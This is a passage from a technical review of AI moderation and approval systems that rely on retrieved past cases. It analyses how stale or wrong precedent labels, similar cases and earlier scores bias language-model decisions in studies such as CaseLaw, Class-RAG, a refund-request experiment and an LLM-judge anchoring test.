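The vote is tied at two each, and the post is labeled mid-risk because the mid-risk cases have a higher average similarity (0.875) than the safe ones (0.84). Suppose the platform then exempts factual accounts of a single person, and moderators relabel the gambling case as safe. Safe now wins three votes to one, although the models and similarities haven't changed. If nobody relabels that case, the post stays mid-risk under the new policy.

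This method is close to the nearest-neighbour baseline that Chen and Zhang used as a reference for pure copying, but Chen and Zhang let every retrieved case vote. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes another variant that gives more weight to more similar memes.

### Adding exceptions to the policy

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty experienced moderators labelled them safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. The researchers then simulated a policy change by adding four exceptions, which cover:

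- sadness or frustration about relationships that isn't hostile, such as missing someone;
- constructive views, such as a story of a couple who came to understand each other;
- legal or safety information that isn't tied to a real event or public controversy;
- factual discussion of one person that doesn't generalise to a whole gender.

The exceptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, while the posts themselves stayed the same.

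When the text of a policy changes, the labels should change with it, so these label changes aren't drift. But they provide a natural test for stale precedents, because a system that follows the new policy and one that repeats old decisions will differ only on the posts whose labels changed.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts relabel a fixed set of posts when the policy changes. Pinterest compares the old and new labels to see what the update changed, then scores its human and AI labellers against the new labels only. If the update changed few labels, a labeller who still applies the old policy can score well overall, so it helps to score the changed posts separately.

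Lu and colleagues didn't publish separate scores, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose a fifth of the test posts changed label, as in the whole benchmark, and each system did as well as before on the rest. Then:

accuracy after = 0.8 × accuracy before + 0.2 × accuracy on changed posts

The last column of the table gives the solution to this for each system, using average recall in place of accuracy. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed one of the comparison systems, Class-RAG, at Meta. It retrieves past examples as CaseLaw does, but a fine-tuned language model reads them and makes the decision.

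| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after | Estimated accuracy on changed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 16% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 22% |
| Model shown unrevised cases | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 | 15% |
| Model given the policy but no cases | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | 31% |

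Llama Guard is a general safety classifier with its own harm categories, so the new exceptions could not affect its answers. Its 15% probably consists of old mistakes that happened to match the new labels. Class-RAG's estimate is almost the same, which suggests that its answers barely changed with the policy.

### Which systems received the new labels

Lu and colleagues report updating case labels only for CaseLaw. They deliberately froze the cases for one comparison model, which had started with the same store as CaseLaw. On mid-risk posts, that model's precision fell from 64.6% to 47.6% and its recall from 63.4% to 47.0%. They describe Class-RAG's store as editable but don't say whether they edited it.

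The large gap after the policy change may therefore mostly reflect which system had the new labels, so it is poor evidence that voting handles new policies better than a model that reads the cases. A fair comparison would give Class-RAG the relabelled cases too. The researchers could also run CaseLaw with its old labels to see how much its score drops. CaseLaw's five-point lead over Class-RAG before the change is better evidence for its method, but that result also comes from the developers' own test on their own benchmark.

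Relabelling would also be harder in practice than in the test, because every post in the benchmark already had its revised label. A fifth of a 40,000-case store is about 8,000 cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that moderators find them by searching for keywords and for cases similar to a few representative posts, then check each result by hand. The accuracy figures don't measure how many cases such a search would miss.

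People still have to interpret the new policy when they relabel the stored cases. If they read an exception too broadly, CaseLaw will apply their reading to every similar post. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the same group of moderators labelled both the stored cases and the test posts.

Some exceptions also depend on details that similarity may not capture. A post explaining how courts divide property after a divorce is exempt, but the same explanation in a post about a celebrity's divorce may not be. The summaries of the two posts could be almost identical, and the vote would then give both the same label.

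### When a model reads the edited cases

Meta designed Class-RAG so that developers could respond to new kinds of harmful prompts without retraining a model. Its library contains prompts, each with a safe or unsafe label and a short explanation. For each new prompt, the system usually retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned Llama 3 then classifies the prompt with these examples in its input.

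Adding examples can make a large difference. On an unfamiliar set of prompts, Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library and 0.791 after the team added examples from two other datasets, one of which was a separate part of that same set. (The measure combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.)

To test whether the model would follow edited labels, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The mix of labels can't explain this difference, since the model still saw two examples of each kind. It seems to have called a prompt unsafe if either its training or the examples suggested that label. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

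Xiaohongshu's exceptions all moved posts towards safe, and Class-RAG adapted poorly to changes in that direction in Meta's test. It might therefore have adapted poorly to these exceptions even with relabelled cases. A vote follows the labels of its cases in either direction, which is useful when moderators have relabelled them correctly but also means that nothing in the system counteracts a wrong label.

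A model that reads the policy can adapt without any relabelled cases. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the company Contextual AI of its own system. The researchers removed one group at a time from a hate-speech policy's list of protected groups, and the system then allowed 97% to 99% of the test sentences about that group. The sentences came from templates and the edit was simple, so Xiaohongshu's exceptions would probably be harder to follow. The model that received Xiaohongshu's policy without cases is weak evidence against this, because it applied even the original policy badly.

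### Repeatable answers without reading the policy

CaseLaw always gives the same answer if its summary, store and settings don't change. Lu and colleagues present this as an advantage over language models, but repeatable answers can still be wrong, as with LLaMA-3-8B's scores.

In one experiment, they compared three ways of preparing 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts for the embedding search, and ran each five times.

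| What the system embedded | Precision, safe / unsafe | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The raw post | 66.0% / 67.4% | None |
| A language model's summary | 73.0% / 74.0% | Slight |
| NoteCap's structured summary | 85.6% / 87.7% | None |

The raw posts produced perfectly stable scores even though about a third of the decisions were wrong. The language model's summaries were less repeatable but more accurate. A developer who measured only consistency would rank the raw posts equal to NoteCap and above the summaries.

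At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues treat shared mistakes and disagreement as separate problems. Low agreement may call for a clearer policy, whereas a shared mistake calls for retraining on the point that everyone got wrong. In CaseLaw, the equivalent of retraining would be correcting the stored labels.

A system can also do well with past cases whose labels are meaningless codes. On their benchmark of Facebook's hate-speech policy, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the policy names attached to past cases with arbitrary codes. Jev was exactly right 52.5% of the time with codes and 50.9% with names, and Laya was exactly right 24.6% of the time with codes and 22.6% with names. Neither model had the written policy descriptions in these conditions. Both still had the text of the posts, so they may have inferred what the cases under each code had in common.

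### Errors that vote together

A vote is most reliable when the errors in the cases' labels are independent. If five cases vote and each has an 80% chance of carrying the right label, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent. But if the five cases are near-copies of one post, and one moderator labelled them all with the same reading of the rule, they will be right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, even though a unanimous vote looks more convincing than a split one.

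Lu and colleagues warn about this and tested the effect of near-duplicates by keeping the store at 40,000 cases while raising the share with at least one close copy from zero to 75%. The average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5. Lost variety is part of the reason, since the store then held only 17,240 distinct groups of cases. But in another test, a store of 5,000 cases scored 72.3, so the duplicates probably also lowered the score by crowding other cases out of the vote. The experiment included no deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't measure how much duplicates amplify a moderator's mistake.

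Common labels can outvote rare ones in the same way. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A platform therefore can't simply store everything it has moderated, because where nearly all posts are safe, as on Bluesky, safe cases could easily outvote violations.

CaseLaw's method for adding new cases could make shared errors worse. The system logs its own decisions, and moderators check a sample from each batch. If they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels, the batch can enter the store. A batch of 1,000 posts could pass with 50 wrong labels, and these would probably cluster among similar posts, because posts that resemble a mislabelled case tend to get the same label. If moderators can see the system's label while they check, anchoring could also lead them to approve some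 of its mistakes.

These copies would also make the next policy change harder to apply. If a store holds five near-copies of a newly exempt post and moderators find and correct only two of them, the three old labels can still outvote the two corrected ones.

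## Refund requests with switched labels and switched facts

Xiaohongshu's voting system uses the facts of a past case to find it and then counts only its label, but a language model that reads the case can respond to both the facts and the label. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), by Junwei Yao and colleagues, measures the two responses separately. The researchers gave models a written policy, a difficult request and three near-copies of that request. They then switched either only the labels on the near-copies or only their facts.

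Switching the labels and switching the facts had opposite effects. Four of the seven models followed the recorded labels, and one of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so even when prompted not to. But without labels, cases that deserved approval made the models less likely to approve the new request, including models that didn't follow the labels.

### A shower that runs cold after ten minutes

In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund on a five-night stay because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported the problem on the first day, with a video, and stayed on. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, as Yao and colleagues paraphrased it, covers an advertised amenity that is missing or doesn't work, but not minor inconveniences. DeepSeek, the main model in the study, approved the request in three of six attempts.

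The researchers wrote three "deny-side" versions of this stay, with facts that call for a refusal. In one, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side. In another, the guests used up the hot water by leaving the tap running for an hour. In the third, they reported the problem three weeks after checkout and had no evidence. The researchers also wrote three "approve-side" versions, in which the host canceled the day before check-in, the hot water failed for a whole winter stay, or there was no running water. DeepSeek then decided the original request six times with each set of precedents.

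| Precedents | Label on each precedent | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Deny-side | DENY | 0 |
| Deny-side | APPROVE | 6 |
| Deny-side | None | 6 |
| Approve-side | None | 0 |

Switching only the labels on the deny-side cases reversed every decision. When the request appeared next to three unlabelled weak complaints, DeepSeek always approved the refund, in one answer on the grounds that the hot water was an amenity that didn't function. Next to three unlabelled serious failures, it always refused and called the same problem a minor inconvenience.

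With each of the four sets of precedents, DeepSeek made the same decision in every run, whereas without precedents two runs would agree only about half the time. But two of the sets produced only approvals and the other two only denials.

### How the researchers chose the requests

Yao and colleagues worked from nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax agency's rules on penalty relief. They reduced each policy to five or six numbered criteria and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts. For each, they wrote three approve-side and three deny-side near-copies, changing one to five details in each copy. In the prompt, they told the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the verified facts. The model received the precedents as the output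 of a database lookup.

Four attempts are too few to identify a close call reliably. If DeepSeek approves a request 10% of the time, it has about a 34% chance of approving it one to three times in four attempts (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), so many fairly clear requests would pass the filter. When DeepSeek decided each of the 65 requests another 34 times, its approval rate stayed between 25% and 75% for only 24 of them. But switching the labels changed approval by 35.1 percentage points on these 24 requests and by 41.5 points on the other 41, so labels can change decisions that the model would usually make the same way.

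The selection is a bigger problem for the other models in the study. A request that is difficult for DeepSeek may be easy for a Claude or GPT model, so the results for those models show how they handle what is hard for DeepSeek, not what is hard for them.

The researchers also wrote the precedents and decided which outcome each precedent's facts called for. To check those decisions, they had three people judge 70 of the near-copies from the policy alone. These people hadn't written the materials and didn't know the intended answers. Their consensus matched the intended answer on all 70. The precedents were therefore clear cases, unlike the requests.

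Nine policies are also a small sample. The label effect was positive in all nine. If labels made no difference, each policy would be equally likely to show a positive or a negative effect, and the chance of all nine having the same sign would be 2/2⁹. This gives a *p*-value of 0.0039, the lowest the test can produce with nine policies. Several of the study's other effects were less consistent across policies and did not reach significance when the researchers tested them policy by policy.

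### Calculating the label effect and the facts contrast

The label effect, *L*, is the change in the approval rate when the same precedents carry APPROVE labels instead of DENY labels. The facts contrast, *F*, is the change when approve-side precedents replace deny-side ones and neither set has labels. If *A*(facts, label) is the share of requests that the model approves, then:

*L* = ½ {[*A*(approve-side, APPROVE) − *A*(approve-side, DENY)] + [*A*(deny-side, APPROVE) − *A*(deny-side, DENY)]}

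*F* = *A*(approve-side, none) − *A*(deny-side, none)

The next table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Each figure comes from 390 decisions. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 51.5%.

| Precedents | With DENY labels | Without labels | With APPROVE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-side | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deny-side | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Putting these figures into the formulas gives:

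*L* = ½ [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] = ½ (33.6 + 44.6) = 39.1 points

*F* = 34.6 − 58.5 = −23.9 points

(Yao and colleagues give *F* as −23.8, because they calculated it before rounding.)

The same table shows what happens when every label is correct. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests with correctly approved cases as precedents and 32.1% with correctly denied ones. This gap of 7.9 points doesn't show that precedents hardly matter, because it is what remains after two large effects nearly cancel out. When the labels stayed the same, switching from deny-side to approve-side facts lowered approval by 36.7 points under APPROVE labels and 25.7 under DENY labels, an average of 31.2. Subtracting that from the average label effect of 39.1 points gives 7.9. Both approval rates are below the 51.5% baseline, so even three correct approvals made DeepSeek less likely to approve the next request.

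Recorded denials had more influence than recorded approvals. Compared with the same cases without labels, APPROVE labels raised approval by 5.4 points on approve-side cases and 18.2 on deny-side cases, while DENY labels lowered it by 28.2 points on approve-side cases and 26.4 on deny-side cases. When Meta's researchers swapped the labels in Class-RAG's library, its model showed a similar imbalance, following the "unsafe" labels far more than the "safe" ones.

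Some of the label effect could come from sound reasoning about precedent. In formal models of legal precedent, a side that has won one case must also win any later case in which its position is at least as strong. If Airbnb gave a refund for a shower head that sprays sideways, it should also give one for hot water that runs out. If it refused a guest who had no running water, it should also refuse the guest whose hot water runs out. The recorded labels were wrong in both of these combinations, which produced the highest and lowest approval rates (76.7% and 6.4%). Here, a labeller who reasons carefully from precedents would make the same decisions as one who copies the labels, and both would repeat the earlier mistakes.

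But this kind of reasoning doesn't explain the whole effect. If Airbnb refused a refund to a guest who waited three weeks to complain, that is no reason to refuse one to a guest who complained on the first day. Yet correct DENY labels on the deny-side cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%, which looks much more like copying.

### Telling the model to ignore past decisions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to follow the labels. Yao and colleagues tested two versions of this instruction with DeepSeek. Telling the model that some past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect to 29.1 points.

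Neither instruction removed the effect. The warning reduced it more than the ban did, but the 95% intervals for the two reductions overlap (9.4 to 25.4 points for the warning and 3.2 to 17.1 for the ban), so the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, it may be because the warning gave the model a reason to doubt the labels.

Letting the model reason before it answered also reduced the label effect only partly. On a separate set of requests to six invented organisations, DeepSeek's label effect was 55.1 points without written reasoning and 37.5 with it. How the precedents reached the model made little difference, with an effect between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether they came in a user's message, in one of the model's own earlier messages or from a lookup tool.

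A developer could eliminate the label effect by deleting the labels before showing the model the cases. The model would still respond to the facts, and that effect was more widespread than the label effect.

### Six Claude and GPT models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of Claude and three of GPT, and also used a second set of near-copies. In the original set, an approve-side case could qualify under a different criterion from the one that made the request hard to decide. For example, the request might be hard to decide because of a problem with the hot water, while the approve-side case qualified because the host canceled before check-in. In the second, "same-rule" set, each near-copy changed only the details relevant to the disputed criterion.

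| Model | Label effect, original | Label effect, same-rule | Facts contrast, original | Facts contrast, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
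| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The label effect was clearly positive in DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna, and not detectable in Opus or Terra. Sol's decisions shifted slightly but significantly away from the labels in the same-rule set. Within each family, the larger models followed the labels less, but they probably differ in training as well as size, so greater ability may not be the reason.

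An average near zero can also hide changes in individual decisions. With the same-rule cases, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the 65 requests and less likely to approve 20. With only three attempts per request in each condition, some of these changes will be noise. Still, a developer should look at individual requests before concluding that a model ignores labels.

All six Claude and GPT models showed a negative facts contrast with both sets of precedents. For DeepSeek, the same-rule figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. In Opus and Sol, the contrast was far stronger when the precedents differed from the request only on the disputed criterion. These two models, which the labels affected least, were also the most affected by closely matched facts.

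### Why strong cases make a request look weak

Showing the model several requests that deserved approval made it less likely to approve the next one. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In one, which they call discriminative inference, the model compares the request with the precedents and identifies what the request lacks. The guests in the precedents had no hot water, or no water at all, and left early, while this guest had ten minutes of hot water and stayed. The model may refuse because of these differences, even if the policy doesn't require a guest to leave.

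The other explanation is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard that the model applies. For example, a lukewarm shower seems trivial next to a house with no water.

The results don't settle the question. For DeepSeek, the facts contrast was almost the same for requests that human readers would approve (−24.6 points) and for those they would deny (−25.0). Opus and Sol showed a stronger contrast with same-rule precedents, which fits the idea that these models look for relevant differences. But a contrast bias could also be stronger when the cases are easier to compare.

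Researchers who study search engines have described a similar effect, called threshold priming. In a 2013 experiment, people who began with irrelevant documents rated later ones more highly than people who began with relevant documents. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in four language models, which rated short passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. The passages of interest all had an official rating of 2 and came after either highly relevant passages, rated 3, or irrelevant ones, rated 0.

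With four passages of each kind, all four models gave the same passages lower average scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones on eight or nine of the ten search topics, depending on the model. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average score was 1.74 after irrelevant passages and 0.88 after highly relevant ones. Llama 2 70B, the larger of the two Llama models, showed a slight effect in the other direction when eight passages came before another eight. All four models are now old, so these results don't show how strong the effect is today.

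The models in that experiment also scored the earlier passages themselves, so they may have reacted to their own scores instead of the texts. Newer models seem to react to their own decisions. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one prompt, and repeated this with 200 different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those after an acceptance.

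Some of this 6.4-point gap is arithmetic. Each batch contained every proposal once, so each acceptance left one fewer acceptable proposal, and even a judge with fixed opinions would show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal, and still found that Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the one before it.

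Xie and Alanwar (*Judged in Company*, 2026) separated the influence of the other texts in a batch from that of the model's own earlier verdicts. They gave five small open-weight models batches of 25 items, either social media comments to check for harm or students' answers to grade. Moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most about 8%. They then edited the model's output partway through a batch. Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

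So the facts of other cases can influence a model even when its earlier verdicts stay the same. This experiment doesn't show whether strong cases lower the next verdict, because the batches were random. It does suggest that verdicts are most likely to change when the answer isn't obvious. When the same models rated reviews from one to five stars, where the answer is usually obvious, a new batch changed whether a review counted as favourable only 3% to 4% of the time.

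### Copying from the most similar case

*Z-ICL* (2022) based its evidence for the copying effect mainly on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which judged whether reviews were positive. Wrong labels made little difference when the examples in the prompt were chosen at random, but they reduced accuracy much more when the examples were the ones most similar to the new review.

One test review of a music player read "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price". The prompt included a similar complaint, labeled "great", about a player that wasn't worth any price, and the model called the test review "great". Changing that one label to "terrible" changed the model's answer to "terrible".

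In a stricter test, the prompt contained an exact copy of the new review, which amounts to showing the model an earlier label for the same item. GPT-J repeated the copy's label 90.8% of the time when the label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, GPT-J answered correctly 26.1% of the time when the label was wrong, which gives a label effect of about 65 points (90.8 − 26.1). The same calculation gives about 76 points for GPT-NeoX, a larger model. However, these models had no written rule to apply, so there was less reason for them to disregard the examples than there was for DeepSeek.

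*Z-ICL* also describes a simple way to reduce copying, which is to label the examples with synonyms of the possible answers. For instance, if the model has to answer "great" or "terrible", the examples can be labeled "good" or "bad". The precedents in the refund study used the same two words the model had to answer with, APPROVE and DENY. A case store could record outcomes in other words, although nobody has shown that this would help a current model that also has a written policy.

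DeepSeek's copying also depended on similarity. Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-copies with those of a randomly chosen request under the same policy. A request about hot water might then come with precedents about a noisy street. The label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, a figure not clearly different from zero. If DeepSeek had simply repeated whichever label was most common in the prompt, the effect would have stayed large.

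The facts contrast was more persistent, shrinking from −30.3 to −16.7 points when the precedents came from another request. Such precedents give the model less information about what this request lacks, so the remainder may be a general contrast bias, though the study can't confirm that.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) tests more directly for blind copying, where a model reuses an answer from the prompt regardless of which example it belongs to. The test places a close paraphrase of the new item among several unrelated examples, then shuffles the answers so that none is attached to the right example. A model guided by similarity should give the answer now attached to the paraphrase. The copy score measures how closely the model's output matches any of the other answers.

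The study trained small models to translate, write database queries and convert spoken-style requests into commands. Its finding that training with only similar examples encourages copying is based on this score. The models also copied when given ordinary, unshuffled prompts. Asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil, one model returned the translation of an example sentence about a riot at Abu Ghraib prison, although the only word the two sentences clearly shared was "Iraq".

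The probe has limits as a test for AI feedback. The shuffled answers include the correct one, so a model that ignored the examples and translated well would also get a fairly high copy score. The researchers treat the probe as a stress test, because no model would meet such a prompt in normal use, and they didn't try it on classification. It would need changes to work with labels such as keep and remove, because when several precedents share a label, an observer can't tell which one the model copied. Borrowing precedents from another request, as in the refund study, is a more practical check for decisions with two outcomes.

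### A case store with flipped labels

In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues chose the precedents themselves. They then built a case store from all 780 near-copies, 12 for each request, and used a keyword search to retrieve the three closest cases under the same policy. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request.

| Model and case store | Label effect | Shift when every stored label is flipped |
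|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full store | +71.0 | +24.9 |
| DeepSeek, without the request's own near-copies | +25.1 | +15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, full store | +11.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, full store | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A positive figure in the last column means the model's decisions moved towards the wrong labels. The shifts for Opus and Sol were too small to distinguish from zero, as were their label effects.

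DeepSeek's label effect was larger here than in the main test, probably because the search returned the closest of the 12 near-copies. Flipping the store caused a much smaller shift than the label effect because retrieved cases often have mixed labels. For example, flipping two approvals and one denial leaves one approval and two denials. If each label had the same influence, this would produce a shift of about 24 points, a third of the full label effect of going from three approvals to three denials.

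The store of cases without near-copies of the request is closer to normal use, since few real case stores will contain several versions of the same complaint. With that store, DeepSeek's label effect was 25.1 points, well above the 6.3 points with precedents from a randomly chosen request, presumably because the search still found the most similar cases available. But Yao and colleagues wrote all the stored cases for the study, as short, clear fact sheets. They have not tested retrieval from real records, which are longer and messier.

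### Agreement with people who read only the policy

A shift towards a precedent's label can be correct, because the label may suit the new request. To measure faithfulness, Yao and colleagues had the same three readers judge 40 of the requests using the written policy and no precedents. The readers reached an approve or deny verdict on 39.

DeepSeek's agreement with the readers' verdicts rose by 20.5 points when the three labels matched the verdict and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it. A model that only copies the labels can therefore look more faithful when they match the readers' verdict.

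The models that didn't follow the labels agreed with the readers less when the search supplied similar cases with correct labels, even though they also had the written policy. GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 points, from 94.9% without precedents. Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7 points, the equivalent of nearly eight of the 39 requests.

This happened even though the stored labels were correct, so fixing labels would not prevent it. The facts of the cases are a more likely cause. When Sol was given precedents without their labels, it agreed with the readers less than when it was given no precedents. This held for both approve-side and deny-side cases in both the original and same-rule sets.

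Flipping the stored labels affected the models differently. DeepSeek's agreement with the readers fell by 23.9 points, as expected if it follows labels. Sol's agreement barely changed. Opus's rose by 12.0 points but was still 7.7 points lower than without precedents. An obviously wrong label may have made Opus give more weight to the rules, but 39 requests are too few to rely on that explanation.

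The readers' verdicts are also less certain than ordinary reference labels. For 35 of the 40 requests, the policy didn't directly settle the answer, so the verdict was a consensus among three people on a close call. When Opus or Sol disagreed with the verdict, they may sometimes have chosen another reasonable reading, and scorers must decide whether to count that as an error. But the policy and the request were the same with and without the precedents, so the precedents must have changed how the models decided.

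## Language-model judges shown an earlier wrong label

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, the wrong labels belonged to similar cases. A labeller may also see an earlier label for the item it is judging, for example when one model reviews another's decisions or a user appeals. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that label is wrong. When GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that another model had mislabelled, it corrected about half as many errors when it could see the wrong label as when it couldn't. A warning to ignore earlier decisions helped in one of their experiments but not in another.

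If a system stores its new labels as precedents, it can repeat its errors in later decisions. Experiments on AI agents that reuse their own past work suggest that storing all of it can be worse than storing nothing new.

### Low scores from an earlier attempt

In their first experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, covering summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

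The judge scored the same text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew this score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text's quality. The table compares the third condition with the first.

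| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell significantly for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, although the drop was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores for code review hardly changed (−0.05 on average), while scores for the other kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

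The judges weren't told that the prior scores were random. A human examiner who heard that an essay had failed last time might also look harder for faults. The experiment therefore shows that the judgments weren't independent, which matters to anyone who counts them as separate opinions, but it doesn't show that relying on the prior scores was irrational.

It is also unclear how much the prior score itself mattered. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also given a prior score. The chance that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary about relativity, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The prompt with the prior score also included an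 attempt number, so the researchers can't separate their effects.

### Compliance labels that people had checked

The second experiment is closer to AI feedback. An Infobip system sorts messages from its customers' campaigns into "compliant", "drifting" and "shaft" (prohibited content). The researchers took 441 samples and used human labels as the reference. The original classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the samples again, and the table shows how it labelled the 222 that Llama had got wrong.

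| What GPT-4.1 saw | Corrected the error | Repeated the error | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier decision | 48 (21.62%) | 146 (65.77%) | 28 |
| A note that this was a revision | 51 (22.97%) | 146 (65.77%) | 25 |
| The revision note, an attempt number and the wrong label | 25 (11.26%) | 181 (81.53%) | 16 |

GPT-4.1 reached the same wrong label by itself for 146 samples, so the added information accounts for only 35 of the 181 repeated errors. Without the first row, a developer would greatly overestimate how many errors the model copied.

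For the 219 samples Llama had labelled correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier decision. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 samples GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without an earlier decision, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the assigned wrong label.

The researchers never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so we can't tell from this experiment whether showing it the original labels would lower its overall accuracy. Without earlier labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples, slightly fewer than Llama, the classifier it was checking. With the original labels, it would make 23 fewer corrections, but it might gain as many correct answers by agreeing with Llama where Llama was right. Its accuracy could then stay the same or rise while it became much worse at catching errors, which is the usual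 purpose of a second review.

These figures do not transfer directly to precedents. An earlier label for the same message is an answer to the question the model faces, whereas a precedent's label is for a different item, and the model can reject it by pointing to a relevant difference. We therefore expect the same item's label to have the stronger influence, other things being equal. The label effect in the refund study was larger for some models, but that study selected difficult requests, showed three cases with matching labels and compared opposite labels with each other.

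### Why a warning helped with labels but not with scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1. They instructed the model either to analyse the item step by step before deciding or to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision information. They tested both remedies on the compliance samples but on only one text in the scoring task, the summary about relativity. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without an earlier decision to the result with one.

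| Prompt | Average score on the summary | Llama's errors corrected | Accuracy where Llama was right | Correct decisions changed to the assigned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 → 3.817 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 → 3.825 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 4.500 → 4.043 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

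The warning worked fairly well on the compliance samples. Accuracy on the samples that Llama had labelled correctly no longer fell, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to five points. GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer of Llama's errors when it saw the wrong label, but the loss was 7.2 points with the warning, compared with 10.4 without it.

Including a prior score in the prompt lowered the summary's score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, so the warning did not reduce the effect. A developer could easily miss this because the warning raised scores whether or not the prompt contained a prior score. Someone who compared only the scores given with a prior score, 3.817 without the warning and 4.043 with it, would wrongly conclude that the warning had undone about half the drop.

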